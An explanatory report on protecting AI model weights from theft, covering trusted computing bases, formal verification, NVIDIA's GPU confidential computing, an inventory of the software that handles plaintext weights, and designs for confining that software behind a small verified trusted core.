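# Formally Verified Minimal Trusted Code for Storing and Serving AI Model Weights

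## What is a trusted computing base, and what does it mean to prove one correct?

The trusted computing base (TCB) is all the hardware and software whose failure could break a stated security property. Formal verification can increase confidence in the software part. Someone writes a mathematical proof that a program satisfies a precise description of its behaviour, under stated assumptions, and a computer checks the proof. Engineers have applied both ideas to operating systems for decades. For a company that develops AI models, an important security property is that the models' weights stay secret. The company needs to know how much hardware and software it has to trust with the weights, and how much of that could feasibly be proved correct.

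### Why weights attract thieves, and why encryption is not enough

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and they encode its core capabilities. To answer a request, a server combines them with the user's text, mostly by multiplying and adding. A study of weight theft by RAND (2024), an American policy research organisation, cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a trained model cost under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Someone who steals the weights avoids the training cost and needs only the model's architecture (a much smaller secret, which the weights themselves may reveal) and some rented chips to run the model without the developer's monitoring or restrictions.

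A state has further reasons to want model weights. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft standard from a cross-industry task force, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) mainly consider a laboratory close to fully automating its own AI research. They argue that at that stage, a model's value comes increasingly from the research it does inside the company and less from paying customers. A rival government that copied the weights would gain the model's ability to do AI research as well as the commercial product.

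Encryption protects weights on a disk or a network cable, but not while they are in use, because ordinary AI chips need the unencrypted numbers for their calculations. Thiergart and colleagues want weights to reach the accelerator (the specialised chip that runs the model) encrypted and to leave it only after re-encryption. Even in that design, data is unencrypted in the accelerator's cores and memory during computation. Any such system therefore holds plaintext (readable) weights somewhere, and on a typical server a lot of software can reach them.

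### Trusted for what?

The word "trusted" is unfortunate because it means only that the system relies on a component, whether or not the component deserves it, so the worst code in a system may well be trusted code. microkerneldude's *Security fiasco* (2014), a post on the blog of the operating-systems researcher Gernot Heiser, includes parts of the processor, the memory and some devices in the trusted computing base (TCB), along with the most privileged software. *Formal System Verification for Trustworthy Embedded Systems* (Andronick, Klein and Murray, 2012) includes only the code that needs verifying "for a given security property to hold". Hardware belongs in the TCB if the question is whether a secret is safe, since a faulty chip can leak it just as a faulty program can. The choice of security property matters more than whether hardware is included, because a system's TCB for secrecy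 can be quite different from its TCB for availability.

A file system, the software that organises data on a disk, can be outside the TCB for secrecy but inside it for availability. Suppose a small program encrypts the weights, attaches a cryptographic tag that reveals any tampering, and hands the result to the file system, while the key stays in separate protected storage. An attacker who takes over the file system cannot read the weights or alter them unnoticed, but he can delete them. Härtig, in *Security Architectures Revisited*, argued that the file system on phones and desktop computers can likewise stay outside the secure platform unless denial of service is a concern. An American military research project later built a drone on similar lines. Heiser (2019), in *Making the (Software) TCB Trustworthy*, shows its design, in which the Linux part of the system handles only encrypted data.

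Secrecy now depends on the encrypting program and the key store, which are far smaller than a file system. An AI developer can survive an outage much more easily than a theft, so this is a good trade. But this approach works only for components that store or transmit weights, because anything that computes with them needs the plaintext.

### From specification to proof

A toy example shows what a proof adds. Imagine an output gate, a component through which all data leaving a protected system must pass, with a cap on the total number of bytes it may release. Its core might be this function, where `sent` is the number of bytes already released and `n` is the number now requested:

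```
allow(sent, n, limit):
    if sent + n <= limit:
        return n
    return 0
```

Verification starts with a specification, the precise statement of what the program must and must not do. The gate's specification is that if `sent` is at most `limit` before the call, `sent` plus the returned number must also be at most `limit`. The function is the implementation, and it violates this specification on a machine with 32-bit numbers, though the error is easy to miss. Such numbers run up to 4,294,967,295 and then wrap round to zero. With a limit of 1,000,000 and 1,000 bytes already sent, a request for 4,294,967,000 bytes produces a computed sum of 704, so the test passes and the gate releases more than four gigabytes.

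Changing the test to `n <= limit - sent` fixes the bug. The proof of the repaired version has two cases. If the test succeeds, the function returns `n`, and adding `sent` to both sides gives `sent + n <= limit`, as the specification requires. If the test fails, the function returns 0, and the total stays at `sent`, which was already within the limit. The subtraction cannot wrap round below zero because `sent` is at most `limit`. The same proof would fail for the original version at the step from the computed sum to the true sum, which is where the bug is.

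Testing would probably have missed the fault, because requests of ordinary size never trigger it and, with the settings above, only 1,000 of the 4.3 billion possible values of `n` do. The proof covers every combination of the three 32-bit inputs in a few lines. There are about 8 × 10²⁸ combinations, and testing them all at a billion per second would take more than two trillion years.

For a real program, nobody should rely on a reader to check such arguments patiently, so the author writes the proof in a formal language and a proof checker checks every step against the rules of logic. The checker can be small. *The seL4 Microkernel* (Heiser, 2025) puts the core of the Isabelle system at a few tens of thousands of lines. The checker applies the same rules whether a professor, a student or a language model wrote the proof.

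The checker cannot determine whether the specification is the right one. A gate that always returns 0 satisfies the specification above but is useless, so the specification needs a second clause requiring the gate to grant every request that fits under the limit. Sorting, the example in Strange Attractor's *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, has the same problem. A program that discards its input and returns a row of zeros satisfies the specification "each element is no larger than any later one."

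A specification can also describe everything a program does, operation by operation. A program is functionally correct if it always behaves as such a specification describes. Proving this rules out whole families of flaws, including buffer overflows (writing past the end of a memory area) and use of memory after its release, because no reasonable specification permits them. A Strange Attractor attributes 70% of all security vulnerabilities to flaws in memory handling.

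There are two ways to produce such proofs. One is to give the claim as a formula to an automated solver, which searches for values that would make it false. The solver either finds a counterexample, reports that none exists, or stops without an answer. It could easily handle the toy gate, and would return a bad request much like the one above. Claims about an operating system involve data structures of any size and every possible sequence of events, and solvers often fail to settle them. People then use interactive proof in a proof assistant such as Isabelle, Rocq or Lean, where the user supplies the plan and the intermediate claims, and the software checks them and fills in routine steps. Heiser explains that the developers of the seL4 microkernel used both methods. They wrote Isabelle proofs about the source code, largely by hand, and used solvers to compare the compiled program with the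 source.

Every proof rests on assumptions. Heiser lists three for seL4: the hardware behaves as expected, the specification means what people think it means, and the proof checker is correct. He worries least about the checker, because its core is small and has already checked a great many proofs. A proof about source code also assumes a correct compiler, unless someone verifies the compiled program too. The proof of the toy gate further assumes that the calling program adds each release to `sent` and that no other program on the machine overwrites that number.

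### The software that keeps programs apart

The kernel, the part of an operating system that runs in the processor's privileged mode with direct access to all memory and devices, is responsible for preventing such overwriting. An attacker who can run code in this mode controls the machine, so the kernel belongs to the TCB for almost any property. The Linux kernel has roughly 20 million lines of code.

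A microkernel is a kernel that provides only isolation, scheduling and communication. Drivers and file systems run outside it as ordinary programs. The computer scientist Jochen Liedtke's strict rule, which the seL4 project's FAQ repeats, is that a function may stay in the kernel only if moving it out would prevent the system from doing its job. The seL4 microkernel has about 10,000 lines of code.

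A hypervisor runs several virtual machines on one computer, each with its own operating system, and keeps them apart. Cloud companies use hypervisors to rent one server to many customers. A flaw in the hypervisor can let one customer read another's data.

An enclave, or trusted execution environment (TEE), is a hardware-protected area that the host's operating system cannot read. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* explains that the processor encrypts data before storing it in memory and decrypts it only when a computation needs it. A protected area that holds a whole virtual machine is called a confidential virtual machine.

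Attestation is a signed report from the hardware that identifies the software running on it. The owner of a secret checks this report before releasing the secret to that software. Härtig described an early form called secure booting, in which the hardware identifies the boot loader, the boot loader identifies the operating system, and so on up the chain, so that a remote computer can verify all of it. Attestation does not show that the software is correct. Formal verification can show this, but the proof is useful only if the server is running the verified program, which attestation can confirm.

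### The attacker

Proving code correct takes a lot of work, but the threat of attack by a well-resourced state justifies it. RAND grades defences in five security levels, according to the attacker each level should stop.

| Level | Attacker that a system at this level should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers making wholly untargeted attempts |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic, moderate-effort attacks |
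| SL3 | Crime syndicates, terrorist organisations, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups, of which the top states can run more than 100 a year |
| SL5 | The handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority |

RAND is less confident about SL5 than about the lower levels. It says a system at any of the first four levels "can likely thwart" its attackers, while one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" of them. In 2024, RAND considered SL5 out of reach. Thiergart and colleagues describe the SL5 attacker as the equivalent of 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, working for years with up to $1 billion and using access that their state has built up over decades.

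Such an attacker has a stock of zero-days, flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about. Prompt patching does not stop them, but a proof might, because it rules out a class of flaws whether or not anyone has found them. At SL4, however, RAND no longer trusts "any software assurances" at critical junctions and wants the essential protections in hardware. A machine-checked proof is a far stronger assurance than testing or review, but RAND's advice still applies because the proof assumes that the hardware is correct.

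Developers are some way from this standard. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) relays a *Financial Times* report of December 4, 2026, that security reviews put both companies at or just below SL3. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. But there is little dispute that developers fall short. In its own risk report in August, Anthropic had said that its current safeguards did not cover sophisticated insiders or state attackers with new zero-day chains, and that no frontier developer meets that bar.

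### Thefts that no software proof prevents

RAND lists 38 ways to steal weights. Seven involve physical access, up to armed break-in and military takeover, and five are human intelligence work such as bribery, extortion and placing an agent among job candidates. Proofs about software don't prevent any of these twelve, and RAND warns that strength against one category of attack does not make up for weakness in another. An attacker can also avoid all the protections around one copy of the weights by stealing a forgotten second copy from a less secure machine.

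A correctness proof offers limited protection against an insider with legitimate access. If an engineer's job includes moving weights between data centres, she can send them to the wrong place while every program involved behaves exactly as specified. Developers can tighten the specification, for instance by requiring a second person's approval, and prove that the software always enforces that rule. Thiergart and colleagues call for dual authorisation of critical operations. But if a foreign service has recruited both approvers, they can steal the weights without violating the proven specification.

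The draft standard leaves open whether companies can vet their staff well enough against such recruitment. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues that SL5 needs counterintelligence support and isolated facilities at secure locations, which private firms cannot provide alone.

A developer can also lose model capabilities or research know-how without anyone copying the weights. In distillation, someone sends a model many questions and trains a second model on the answers. Townsend's *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) reported in September that the NSA, CISA and the FBI had accused China-based companies of doing this to US frontier models. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) puts the number of companies at six and names the targets as Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. Even a perfectly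 verified server would have answered those questions, because its specification requires it to answer questions. Research know-how is even harder to confine. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes that some of it can leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen.

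## Which software handles model weights in readable form?

Three kinds of programs on an AI server belong to the TCB for secrecy: programs that must read plaintext weights to do their job, programs that only move those weights, and programs that don't use the weights but have enough privilege to read any memory on the machine.

### Training and checkpoints

Weights first exist in the memory of the accelerators that train the model. A framework, most often PyTorch, allocates that memory, runs the calculations and updates the weights after each step. It uses the accelerators through CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for general computation on graphics processors (GPUs). Part of CUDA runs as a library inside the training program, and a separate driver runs in the operating system's kernel.

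A frontier model is too large for one GPU, so the developer spreads it over many. In one common scheme, each GPU stores a slice of the weights and collects the other slices from the other GPUs just before using them. NVIDIA's NCCL library carries out these exchanges, called collective communication. The slices travel over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs, or over a network if the GPUs are in different machines. Network cards can read GPU memory directly to save time, and one of the five kernel modules in NVIDIA's Linux driver exists to support this. The card and its firmware then have access to plaintext weights as well.

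The training program periodically saves a checkpoint, a complete copy of the weights from which it can resume after a crash. It copies the weights from the GPUs to ordinary memory, packs them into files and passes the files to the operating system. If it encrypts them first, the file system and the storage servers handle only ciphertext. Otherwise, every storage server, backup job and administrator with read access becomes part of the TCB.

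### Storage and key release

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs, sets out a reference design for the remaining steps, from stored file to running model. The design assumes that an attacker controls the storage and the network, so it relies on neither to keep data secret. Stolen ciphertext still has some value, because a thief can keep it until they get the key or someone breaks the cipher.

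The key sits in a key-management service, a server that holds keys and uses them only as its policy allows. Release takes four steps:

1. The enclave that will run the model opens an encrypted connection to the service.
2. It sends an attestation report containing a public key that it has just generated.
3. The service checks the hardware's signature and compares the reported software with the list in its policy.
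4. If both are in order, the service encrypts the weights' key with the enclave's public key and sends it back. Only the enclave can decrypt it.

The key-management service never handles the weights, but it belongs to the TCB because anyone who controls it or can edit its policy can decrypt them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give the example of an attacker who takes over a developer's cloud administrator account, finds the encrypted weights in storage and grants himself the right to decrypt them with a single policy edit. The login system that protects such accounts is therefore also part of the TCB. If the policy is out of date and still accepts an old enclave program with a known flaw, an attacker can start that program, pass attestation and exploit the flaw.

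The design can avoid the cloud provider's key service by generating and keeping the key inside the enclave, which RAND effectively requires at SL4 and SL5. The developer then has to write correct code to replace the key service and run it inside the enclave.

### Loading and inference

Most current designs load weights through a confidential virtual machine. A program in the virtual machine downloads the encrypted file, decrypts it into memory, parses it and passes the weights to the framework. CUDA then encrypts them again and sends them to the GPU, which decrypts them into its own memory. The virtual machine and the GPU therefore each hold a plaintext copy, and anything with access to the virtual machine's memory can read the copy there.

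The second encryption runs in OpenSSL, a widely used general-purpose cryptography library. Asad and Grunseid (2026) confirmed this in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* by attaching a probe to OpenSSL's decryption function and copying 8.25 GiB from a GPU back to the virtual machine. The probe recorded 17,505 calls covering 8.44 GiB, so practically every byte went through the library. Transfers ran at about 10 GB per second per GPU, with one processor core doing the encryption.

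Pattern Labs and Anthropic also describe a design in which only the accelerator can obtain the key, and the software on the main processor forwards ciphertext it cannot read. The loading program and its operating system would then never handle the weights in readable form. NVIDIA's current design doesn't work this way.

Once the weights are on the GPU, an inference engine runs the model. vLLM, a widely used open-source engine, starts a worker process for each GPU. The engine queues requests, groups them into batches and starts computations on the GPU, using PyTorch for much of the work. It can also copy any part of the weights back out of GPU memory, since it has the same access to that memory as the code that loaded them.

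The engine also processes text from strangers. It typically shares a virtual machine with a web server, a request parser and, for some models, image decoders. An attacker who finds a flaw in one of these may be able to run code in the same virtual machine as the weights. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists vulnerable inference code inside the virtual machine among the dangers that confidential computing does not address. Pattern Labs and Anthropic add the virtual machine's Linux kernel, the Docker packaging system, PyTorch, and the clients that look up network addresses and set up secure connections, though many of these components have nothing to do with running a model.

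### The software underneath

On an ordinary server, several more layers have enough privilege to reach the weights. The host's kernel and hypervisor can read the memory of every virtual machine. The boot firmware runs before either of them and can alter both. The baseboard management controller, a small computer on the motherboard with its own processor, software and network connection, lets technicians restart, monitor and repair the server remotely. On many machines, it can also replace the boot firmware.

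Confidential computing is designed to remove this group from the TCB for secrecy by hiding the virtual machine's memory from the host. NVIDIA therefore trusts the platform's operator to keep the service running but not with unencrypted weights or keys. The operator still supplies the firmware that boots the virtual machine, and attestation has to cover this firmware because it runs inside the protected area.

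The virtual machine's own operating system still has access to the readable weights. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) points out that Intel's technology for confidential virtual machines (TDX) requires the user to trust the whole guest operating system and its services. Intel's older enclaves protected a single program and could run with only a thin compatibility layer. TDX is much easier to use because ordinary AI software runs unmodified, but it puts a full copy of Linux in the same protected environment as the weights.

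Debugging and monitoring tools are easy to forget in such an inventory. A debugger is designed to read another program's memory, and a crash dump may write that memory to disk. Confidential mode switches off NVIDIA's GPU tracing tools because they could leak protected data, but it doesn't switch off tools that watch ordinary programs inside the virtual machine. Asad and Grunseid's probe only counted calls, but an administrator of the virtual machine could use a similar probe to copy the data.

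### How NVIDIA extends the protected area to the GPU

A confidential virtual machine would do little to protect the weights if they were exposed once they reached the GPU. NVIDIA added confidential computing to its GPUs with the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, but has published only outlines of the design. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) reconstructed much of the rest in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* by modifying the open parts of the driver, intercepting calls to the closed parts and comparing the results with NVIDIA's patents.

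Three small processors on the GPU perform most of the security work:

- The Foundation Security Processor (FSP) starts first. It checks NVIDIA's signatures on the firmware that the driver supplies and then starts the GSP.
- The GPU System Processor (GSP) manages the GPU's resources and takes commands from the kernel driver. It also holds the GPU's end of the encrypted session.
- The Secure Processor (SEC2) sets up the protected region of GPU memory, verifies signed commands and erases memory that programs have released. It also appears to produce the attestation report.

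It is unclear which processor handles attestation. NVIDIA's patents assign it to SEC2, but its engineers assigned it to the FSP in a talk. Gu and colleagues think NVIDIA probably moved the function at some stage. They note that this doesn't affect security, because both processors are inside the trusted boundary. The discrepancy does show how little outsiders can establish about code that has to be trusted with the weights.

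The encrypted session begins when the kernel driver in the virtual machine and the GSP agree on a shared secret using SPDM, an industry protocol. On an H100, they derive 44 keys from this secret. Six protect traffic with the GSP, six protect traffic to SEC2, and 32 belong to the eight copy engines, which move large blocks of data such as weights. The copy engines use separate keys for each direction and for kernel and user programs.

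The GPU cannot read the virtual machine's private memory, so the two exchange data through a staging buffer, an area of ordinary memory that the host can also read. The sender encrypts the data before putting it there. The receiver fetches it, checks that nobody has altered it and decrypts it into protected memory. Counters let the receiver reject replayed messages.

A hardware firewall also stops the host from reading the GPU's protected memory or most of its control registers. Gu and colleagues read all 4,194,304 positions in the window through which the host normally reaches the registers. In confidential mode, only 1,042 returned a value other than zero or an error code. NVIDIA has not documented what these registers do, and the researchers asked the company to explain why the registers need to remain visible.

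They then examined six routes by which data passes between the virtual machine and the GPU. Most of the bulk data they could observe was encrypted, but some of its metadata was not. The host could read the headers of commands to the GSP and change the markers that control their order, which might cause the GPU to repeat or skip a command. It could also tamper with the signal to the driver that an erasure is complete. None of these weaknesses revealed weights.

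Gu and colleagues could not assess CUDA's own route, which matters most for weights. CUDA's runtime and user-mode driver are closed-source, as is the firmware on all three security processors. They call their account of how CUDA protects weights in transit "reasoned speculation", although Asad and Grunseid's later measurement of the OpenSSL calls supports part of it. The kernel driver and NVIDIA's attestation tools are open to inspection.

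In their experiments, Gu and colleagues also loaded their own version of OpenSSL into the virtual machine and could then see the session keys that CUDA was using. They owned the virtual machine, so this was not a break-in. But an attacker who gained the same control could see the keys too, and the encryption between the virtual machine and the GPU would then give no protection.

### From Hopper to Blackwell

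The main change in NVIDIA's next generation, Blackwell, is that it encrypts NVLink traffic between GPUs, so someone who taps those links or takes over a switch no longer obtains readable data. Early software for Hopper allowed a confidential virtual machine only one GPU. Later versions allowed several but encrypted only their links to the main processor, leaving data that crossed NVLink and the switches between GPUs in plaintext for speed. Asad and Grunseid ran models across eight Blackwell GPUs with NVLink traffic encrypted and found that inference was about 1–3% slower with well-configured software and 30–40% slower with poor configurations.

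Driver code examined by Gu and colleagues indicates that SEC2 can start the GSP on Blackwell, whereas the FSP started it on Hopper.

NVIDIA plans to replace the staging buffer with trusted I/O, in which the GPU reads the virtual machine's private memory directly and hardware encrypts the link. Linux 6.19, released in February 2026, added initial support for the link encryption and device authentication this requires. Asad and Grunseid still found staging buffers and OpenSSL in use that June. Trusted I/O would remove OpenSSL from this path, but it would also give the GPU direct access to the virtual machine's memory and require more of the processor maker's code to control that access.

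### The inventory

The table lists the main components and the access each has. Figures marked "est." are rough. A program's size is only a loose guide to how many flaws it has.

| Component | Approximate lines of code | Source public? | Access to plaintext weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel, on the host and again in the guest | 32.4 million | Yes | Guest kernel can read the virtual machine's memory; so can the host kernel without confidential computing |
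| Hypervisor (KVM and QEMU) | KVM is in the Linux figure; QEMU over 1 million (est.) | Yes | Can read guest memory without confidential computing |
| NVIDIA kernel modules | About 1 million (est.) | Yes | Control GPU memory and hold the session's master secret |
| CUDA runtime and user-mode driver | Unpublished | No | Read weights and send them to the GPU |
| OpenSSL | Several hundred thousand (est.) | Yes | Reads weights in order to encrypt them |
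| GPU firmware (FSP, GSP, SEC2) | Unpublished | No | Controls the GPU's protected memory |
| PyTorch | 920,000 without its Python code; 1.9 million with Python and tests (est.) | Yes | Reads and computes with weights |
| vLLM | Several hundred thousand (est.) | Yes | Loads weights and directs inference |
| NCCL | Tens of thousands (est.) | Yes | Moves weights between GPUs, mainly in training |
| Network stack: drivers, card firmware | Drivers are mostly in the Linux figure; firmware unpublished | Drivers mostly; firmware rarely | Only ciphertext if a program encrypts first; direct reads of GPU memory in some training clusters |
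| Management controller | Varies by maker | Often not | None directly, but may replace boot firmware |
| Debugging and monitoring tools | Varies | Mixed | Can read other programs' memory if run with enough privilege |
| Key-management service | Varies | Often not | None directly, but releases the key |

The Linux figure comes from *Linux Kernel 7.2 Hits 43 Million Lines*, for which sk ran four counting tools on a June 2026 test version. The 43 million in the title includes comments, blank lines and files that are not source code. Even 32.4 million is well above the 20 million or so that people often quote, and it is far more than any one server runs. Most of the kernel is drivers, and a machine with NVIDIA GPUs has no reason to load the AMD graphics driver, which is about 6.35 million lines.

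NVIDIA's kernel modules contain roughly a million lines of code, and the available counts differ too much to support a more precise figure. *NVIDIA Open GPU Kernel Modules Comprehensive Source Code Analysis* (2025), an anonymous blog post, counts about 935,000 lines in version 580.95.05. Debian's *File*, a page in the Linux distribution's source archive, gives 1.17 million lines of C and C++ for an older release. The blog post is the weaker source because it lists one file at 159,862 lines, while Debian lists an earlier version of that file at 6,205 lines and 158,585 bytes. The blogger evidently mistook bytes for lines.

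For PyTorch, OpenNN's *Source lines of code* counts 920,576 lines in version 2.12.0, excluding Python, tests and third-party libraries. OpenNN makes a smaller competitor and benefits from a high count, but it lists the directories it included, so anyone can repeat the count. Factory's *PyTorch overview*, a machine-generated guide, gives roughly 1.9 million lines because it includes Python and apparently tests. vLLM is mostly Python, which adds the Python interpreter to the TCB too. Much of vLLM's code supports different models, chips and features. The Biggish's *Nano-vLLM distills inference engine design into 1,200 lines of readable Python* describes a miniature version that reaches about 90% of vLLM's speed in favourable conditions.

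NVIDIA's kernel modules, PyTorch and vLLM total more than two million lines of code, about 200 times the size of the seL4 microkernel, even excluding Linux and the closed components. Nobody has proved software of that size correct. A developer who wants proofs must first prevent most of this code from accessing the plaintext weights.

### Why training has the longer list

An inference server performs a single task, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic expect that a well-designed enclave for it could load many different models and seldom need changing. The server's output is also small compared with the weights, so an output gate could limit the number of bytes that leave. A training cluster, however, has to export the complete weights every time it saves a checkpoint. A byte limit that allows legitimate checkpoints would also allow theft of the weights, so the developer has to prove that everything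 leaving the cluster is encrypted under the right key.

Training also uses most of the software on the inference list. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, a program scores them, and the training software adjusts the weights based on the scores. After each update, the new weights go in plaintext to another set of programs, the servers that produce the answers. In May 2026 vLLM introduced standard functions for sending them, either through NCCL or through a CUDA feature that lets programs on the same machine share GPU memory.

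Researchers' work adds more software to this list. They change training code constantly, and each change would require approving a new version for attestation. They use profilers to find slow steps, but confidential mode disables some of the most useful ones. They also run evaluations and fine-tuning jobs, which all need access to the model.

Protection also adds more overhead in training. Asad and Grunseid measured a 10–13% slowdown when training on eight GPUs in one machine, all of it from encrypting traffic between the GPUs. They did not measure training across several machines, which they expect to be harder to protect, and frontier training runs need thousands of GPUs.

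If a developer trains a model outside an enclave, the finished weights exist in plaintext before the inference system's protections apply. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest either hardening the training servers as far as possible and destroying the unencrypted copies once the encrypted version is ready, or training inside an enclave from the start.

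## How small can the trusted code be?

The weights could stay secret without a proof that PyTorch, vLLM and CUDA are correct, which nobody is likely to produce. A program that reads the weights can leak them only by getting information out of the machine. If a much smaller program controls everything that leaves, the large ones can be buggy or even malicious without exposing the weights. This approach, called confinement, could cut the code that needs a proof from tens of millions of lines to a few tens of thousands, though each published prototype covers only part of the job.

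### The confinement argument

The argument has five premises:

1. A program can reveal the weights only by doing something that an attacker can observe.
2. An isolation layer (a small kernel or hypervisor) blocks every such action by the inference software, except sending data to an output gate.
3. The gate releases too little data for anyone to rebuild the weights.
4. A key-release service gives the weights' key only to a machine running that isolation layer and that gate.
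5. The hardware works as its makers describe.

If all five hold, the inference engine, the framework and the GPU driver are no longer part of the TCB for secrecy. The isolation layer, the gate, the key-release service and the hardware remain in it. A compromised engine could still give wrong answers, mix up users' conversations or stop working, so the developer would still have to patch it.

The first premise is close to a definition, but "observe" has a broad meaning. For example, a malicious engine could encode weights in the delays between answers. The isolation layer can make such signals harder to detect by keeping other programs off the same chips, but it cannot eliminate them.

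The third premise is plausible for inference because answers are small compared with the weights, although a proof would need an exact limit on what they reveal. The gate also has to encrypt the answers itself. If the engine encrypted them, it could send an encrypted slice of the weights in place of a customer's answer, and the gate would see only ciphertext. A gate that receives plaintext can at least check that the output consists of valid tokens and send it to the customer who asked.

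The isolation premise is the hardest to satisfy on an AI server, because the accelerators can move data too.

### Devices as a way out

Direct memory access (DMA) lets a device read and write main memory without going through the processor or its memory protection. A malicious engine could use its GPU to copy the weights into another program's memory, and that program could send them out. An input-output memory management unit (IOMMU) prevents this by checking each device's requests against a table of permitted addresses. Only the isolation layer may edit that table, so its table-editing code belongs to the TCB.

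Sharing a GPU can also leak data, because the next user may find what the last one left in the GPU's memory or registers. A frontier developer can largely avoid this by assigning each GPU to one model at a time and resetting it before reuse.

A large model also needs several GPUs, and the isolated area has to include all of them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design treats the accelerator as a single device and does not cover the links between accelerators. Blackwell's encryption protects NVLink traffic from someone tapping the link, but the developer must still control which GPUs can exchange data. Asad and Grunseid report that confidential mode blocks direct transfers between a GPU and a network card, so data sent between machines has to pass through both machines' main processors. This makes it harder to split inference across machines, but it also gives a trusted program a place to check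 where the data is going.

On NVIDIA's current hardware, a compromised driver could write plaintext weights to the staging buffer between the virtual machine and the GPU, where an attacker who also controlled the host could read them. The developer therefore has to trust either the GPU driver or the host.

A developer that owns its servers can keep the buffer out of the attacker's reach by replacing the host's Linux and hypervisor with a small trusted hypervisor, but one that rents servers from a cloud company usually cannot do this. Trusted I/O will remove the need for this buffer, but something will still have to stop software in the virtual machine from sharing other memory with the host.

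### Five ways to shrink the trusted code

A confidential virtual machine removes the host from the TCB. However, *RealmEye* (2026) points out that an attacker who breaks in through a network service can still install hidden software and steal the weights from inside the machine.

The software image should be fixed and attested. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend starting from an empty image and adding only the libraries the program needs. They also recommend reproducible builds, in which several parties compile the same source and check that they get identical programs. Otherwise, an attacker who controls the build server could insert code that would pass attestation.

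*Here is a GIFT* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the inference engine vLLM received about 7,500 code changes in a year and loads 244 libraries. Edgeless Systems, a confidential-computing company, considers it impractical to review such code regularly. It instead runs the inference code in a sandbox inside the confidential environment, where the code can communicate only with the GPU and an encryption proxy. The company does this to protect users' data, but the same arrangement could protect weights. However, the sandbox is ordinary unverified software, so there is no proof that it confines the code.

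The network and storage drivers can run in isolated compartments that receive only ciphertext. The GPU driver and the inference engine can share a compartment that has the plaintext but no network connection. An attacker who takes over one compartment then gets either unreadable data or readable data with no way to send it out.

The key-release service can run separately, on the developer's own machine. This prevents a cloud administrator from granting himself access, but the developer then has to protect the keys, secure the network connection and check attestation reports correctly. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also suggest keeping the service offline except when a server needs to load a model, which would suit a fleet that loads its weights once and then runs for weeks.

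The server can omit the command line, debugger and remote management program, so that someone with stolen administrator credentials has nothing to log in to. *C8s* (Asad, McClurg and Andrade, 2026), a design for confidential computing clusters, treats even the service's own operators as untrusted. Amazon designed its Nitro servers to give its staff no access to customers' data, and NCC Group, an outside security firm, reviewed that claim. The drawback is that engineers can't log in to find out why a server is slow or failing.

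### Anthropic's trusted loader

The design that Anthropic published with Pattern Labs (now Irregular) in June 2025 uses most of these methods, but it does not confine the code that reads the weights. Its central component, which the paper calls a "model loader and invoker", is an enclave program that decrypts the weights and runs the model. This program can communicate with the outside world only through a single tunnel to the host. The paper also uses "loader" for the untrusted host program that starts the enclave and forwards its traffic.

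The enclave program should rarely need changing, so a proof about it might stay valid for a long time. But the design relies on people auditing the source code to ensure that the program doesn't leak the weights through the tunnel. The audit has to cover everything in the enclave, potentially including PyTorch and Linux.

A developer could make this design confined by splitting the program in two. A small loader would hold the key, decrypt the weights and control the tunnel. A large invoker would run the model but could communicate only with the loader and the GPUs. Only the loader and the mechanism that separates it from the invoker would then need a proof.

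Outsiders cannot tell how much of the design Anthropic uses. *OpenPcc* (2026), which compares six confidential inference systems, describes the paper as a high-level overview with no deployable implementation and found no published code or binaries.

### ASGARD, a working example on a small device

*ASGARD* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) protects models on a Rockchip RK3588S, an Arm-based chip with a small AI accelerator called a neural processing unit (NPU). It assumes that an attacker controls the device's Android system and wants to steal a model stored on the device. The model runs in a separate virtual machine, which a small hypervisor protects from Android.

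The hypervisor enforces three rules for the NPU:

- Only the hypervisor can change the memory tables, the IOMMU and the NPU's reset control.
- The NPU serves at most one virtual machine at a time.
- The hypervisor resets the NPU whenever it changes hands, so no data remains for the next user.

The original hypervisor had about 12,000 lines of code. Protecting the NPU added 2,000 lines for the IOMMU driver and around 200 for assigning and resetting the device. Moon and colleagues avoided another 13,000 lines by letting Android manage the IOMMU's power and clock. This is safe on the RK3588S because turning off an IOMMU also turns off the device behind it, but on a different chip the device might keep running with its memory accesses unchecked.

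They also cut the virtual machine's software from 28 MB to 17.4 MB. They disabled 471 of the 915 options in its Linux kernel, removed the command-line tools and made the AI application the first program to start.

The protection had little effect on speed. MobileNetV1, an image classifier, took 2.01% longer than it did unprotected. In a separate test of six models, results ranged from 1.4% faster to 6.1% slower. A small text-generation model was initially 34% slower because the NPU kept returning operations to the processor, which required leaving the protected area each time. Grouping those operations reduced the slowdown to 3.3%.

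Several features of ASGARD do not carry over to a data centre:

- ASGARD keeps Android out but does not confine the software inside the virtual machine. Its Linux kernel and the NPU maker's closed driver still have to be trustworthy, so the 14,200 lines cover only the isolation layer.
- Each virtual machine had 512 MB of memory and a single NPU. A frontier model needs many GPUs with fast links between them.
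- Resetting the NPU clears its registers, and the researchers turned off its optional internal memory. A Blackwell GPU has more than 180 GB of memory and several processors running closed firmware, so it is much harder to show that a reset leaves nothing behind.
- The image classifiers return a label without confidence scores. A language model returns long texts to millions of people, which gives an attacker far more output to exploit.

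Moon and colleagues also excluded physical attacks and side channels (leaks through timing, power use and similar effects). They examined a list of possible attacks by hand but did not prove any properties of the code.

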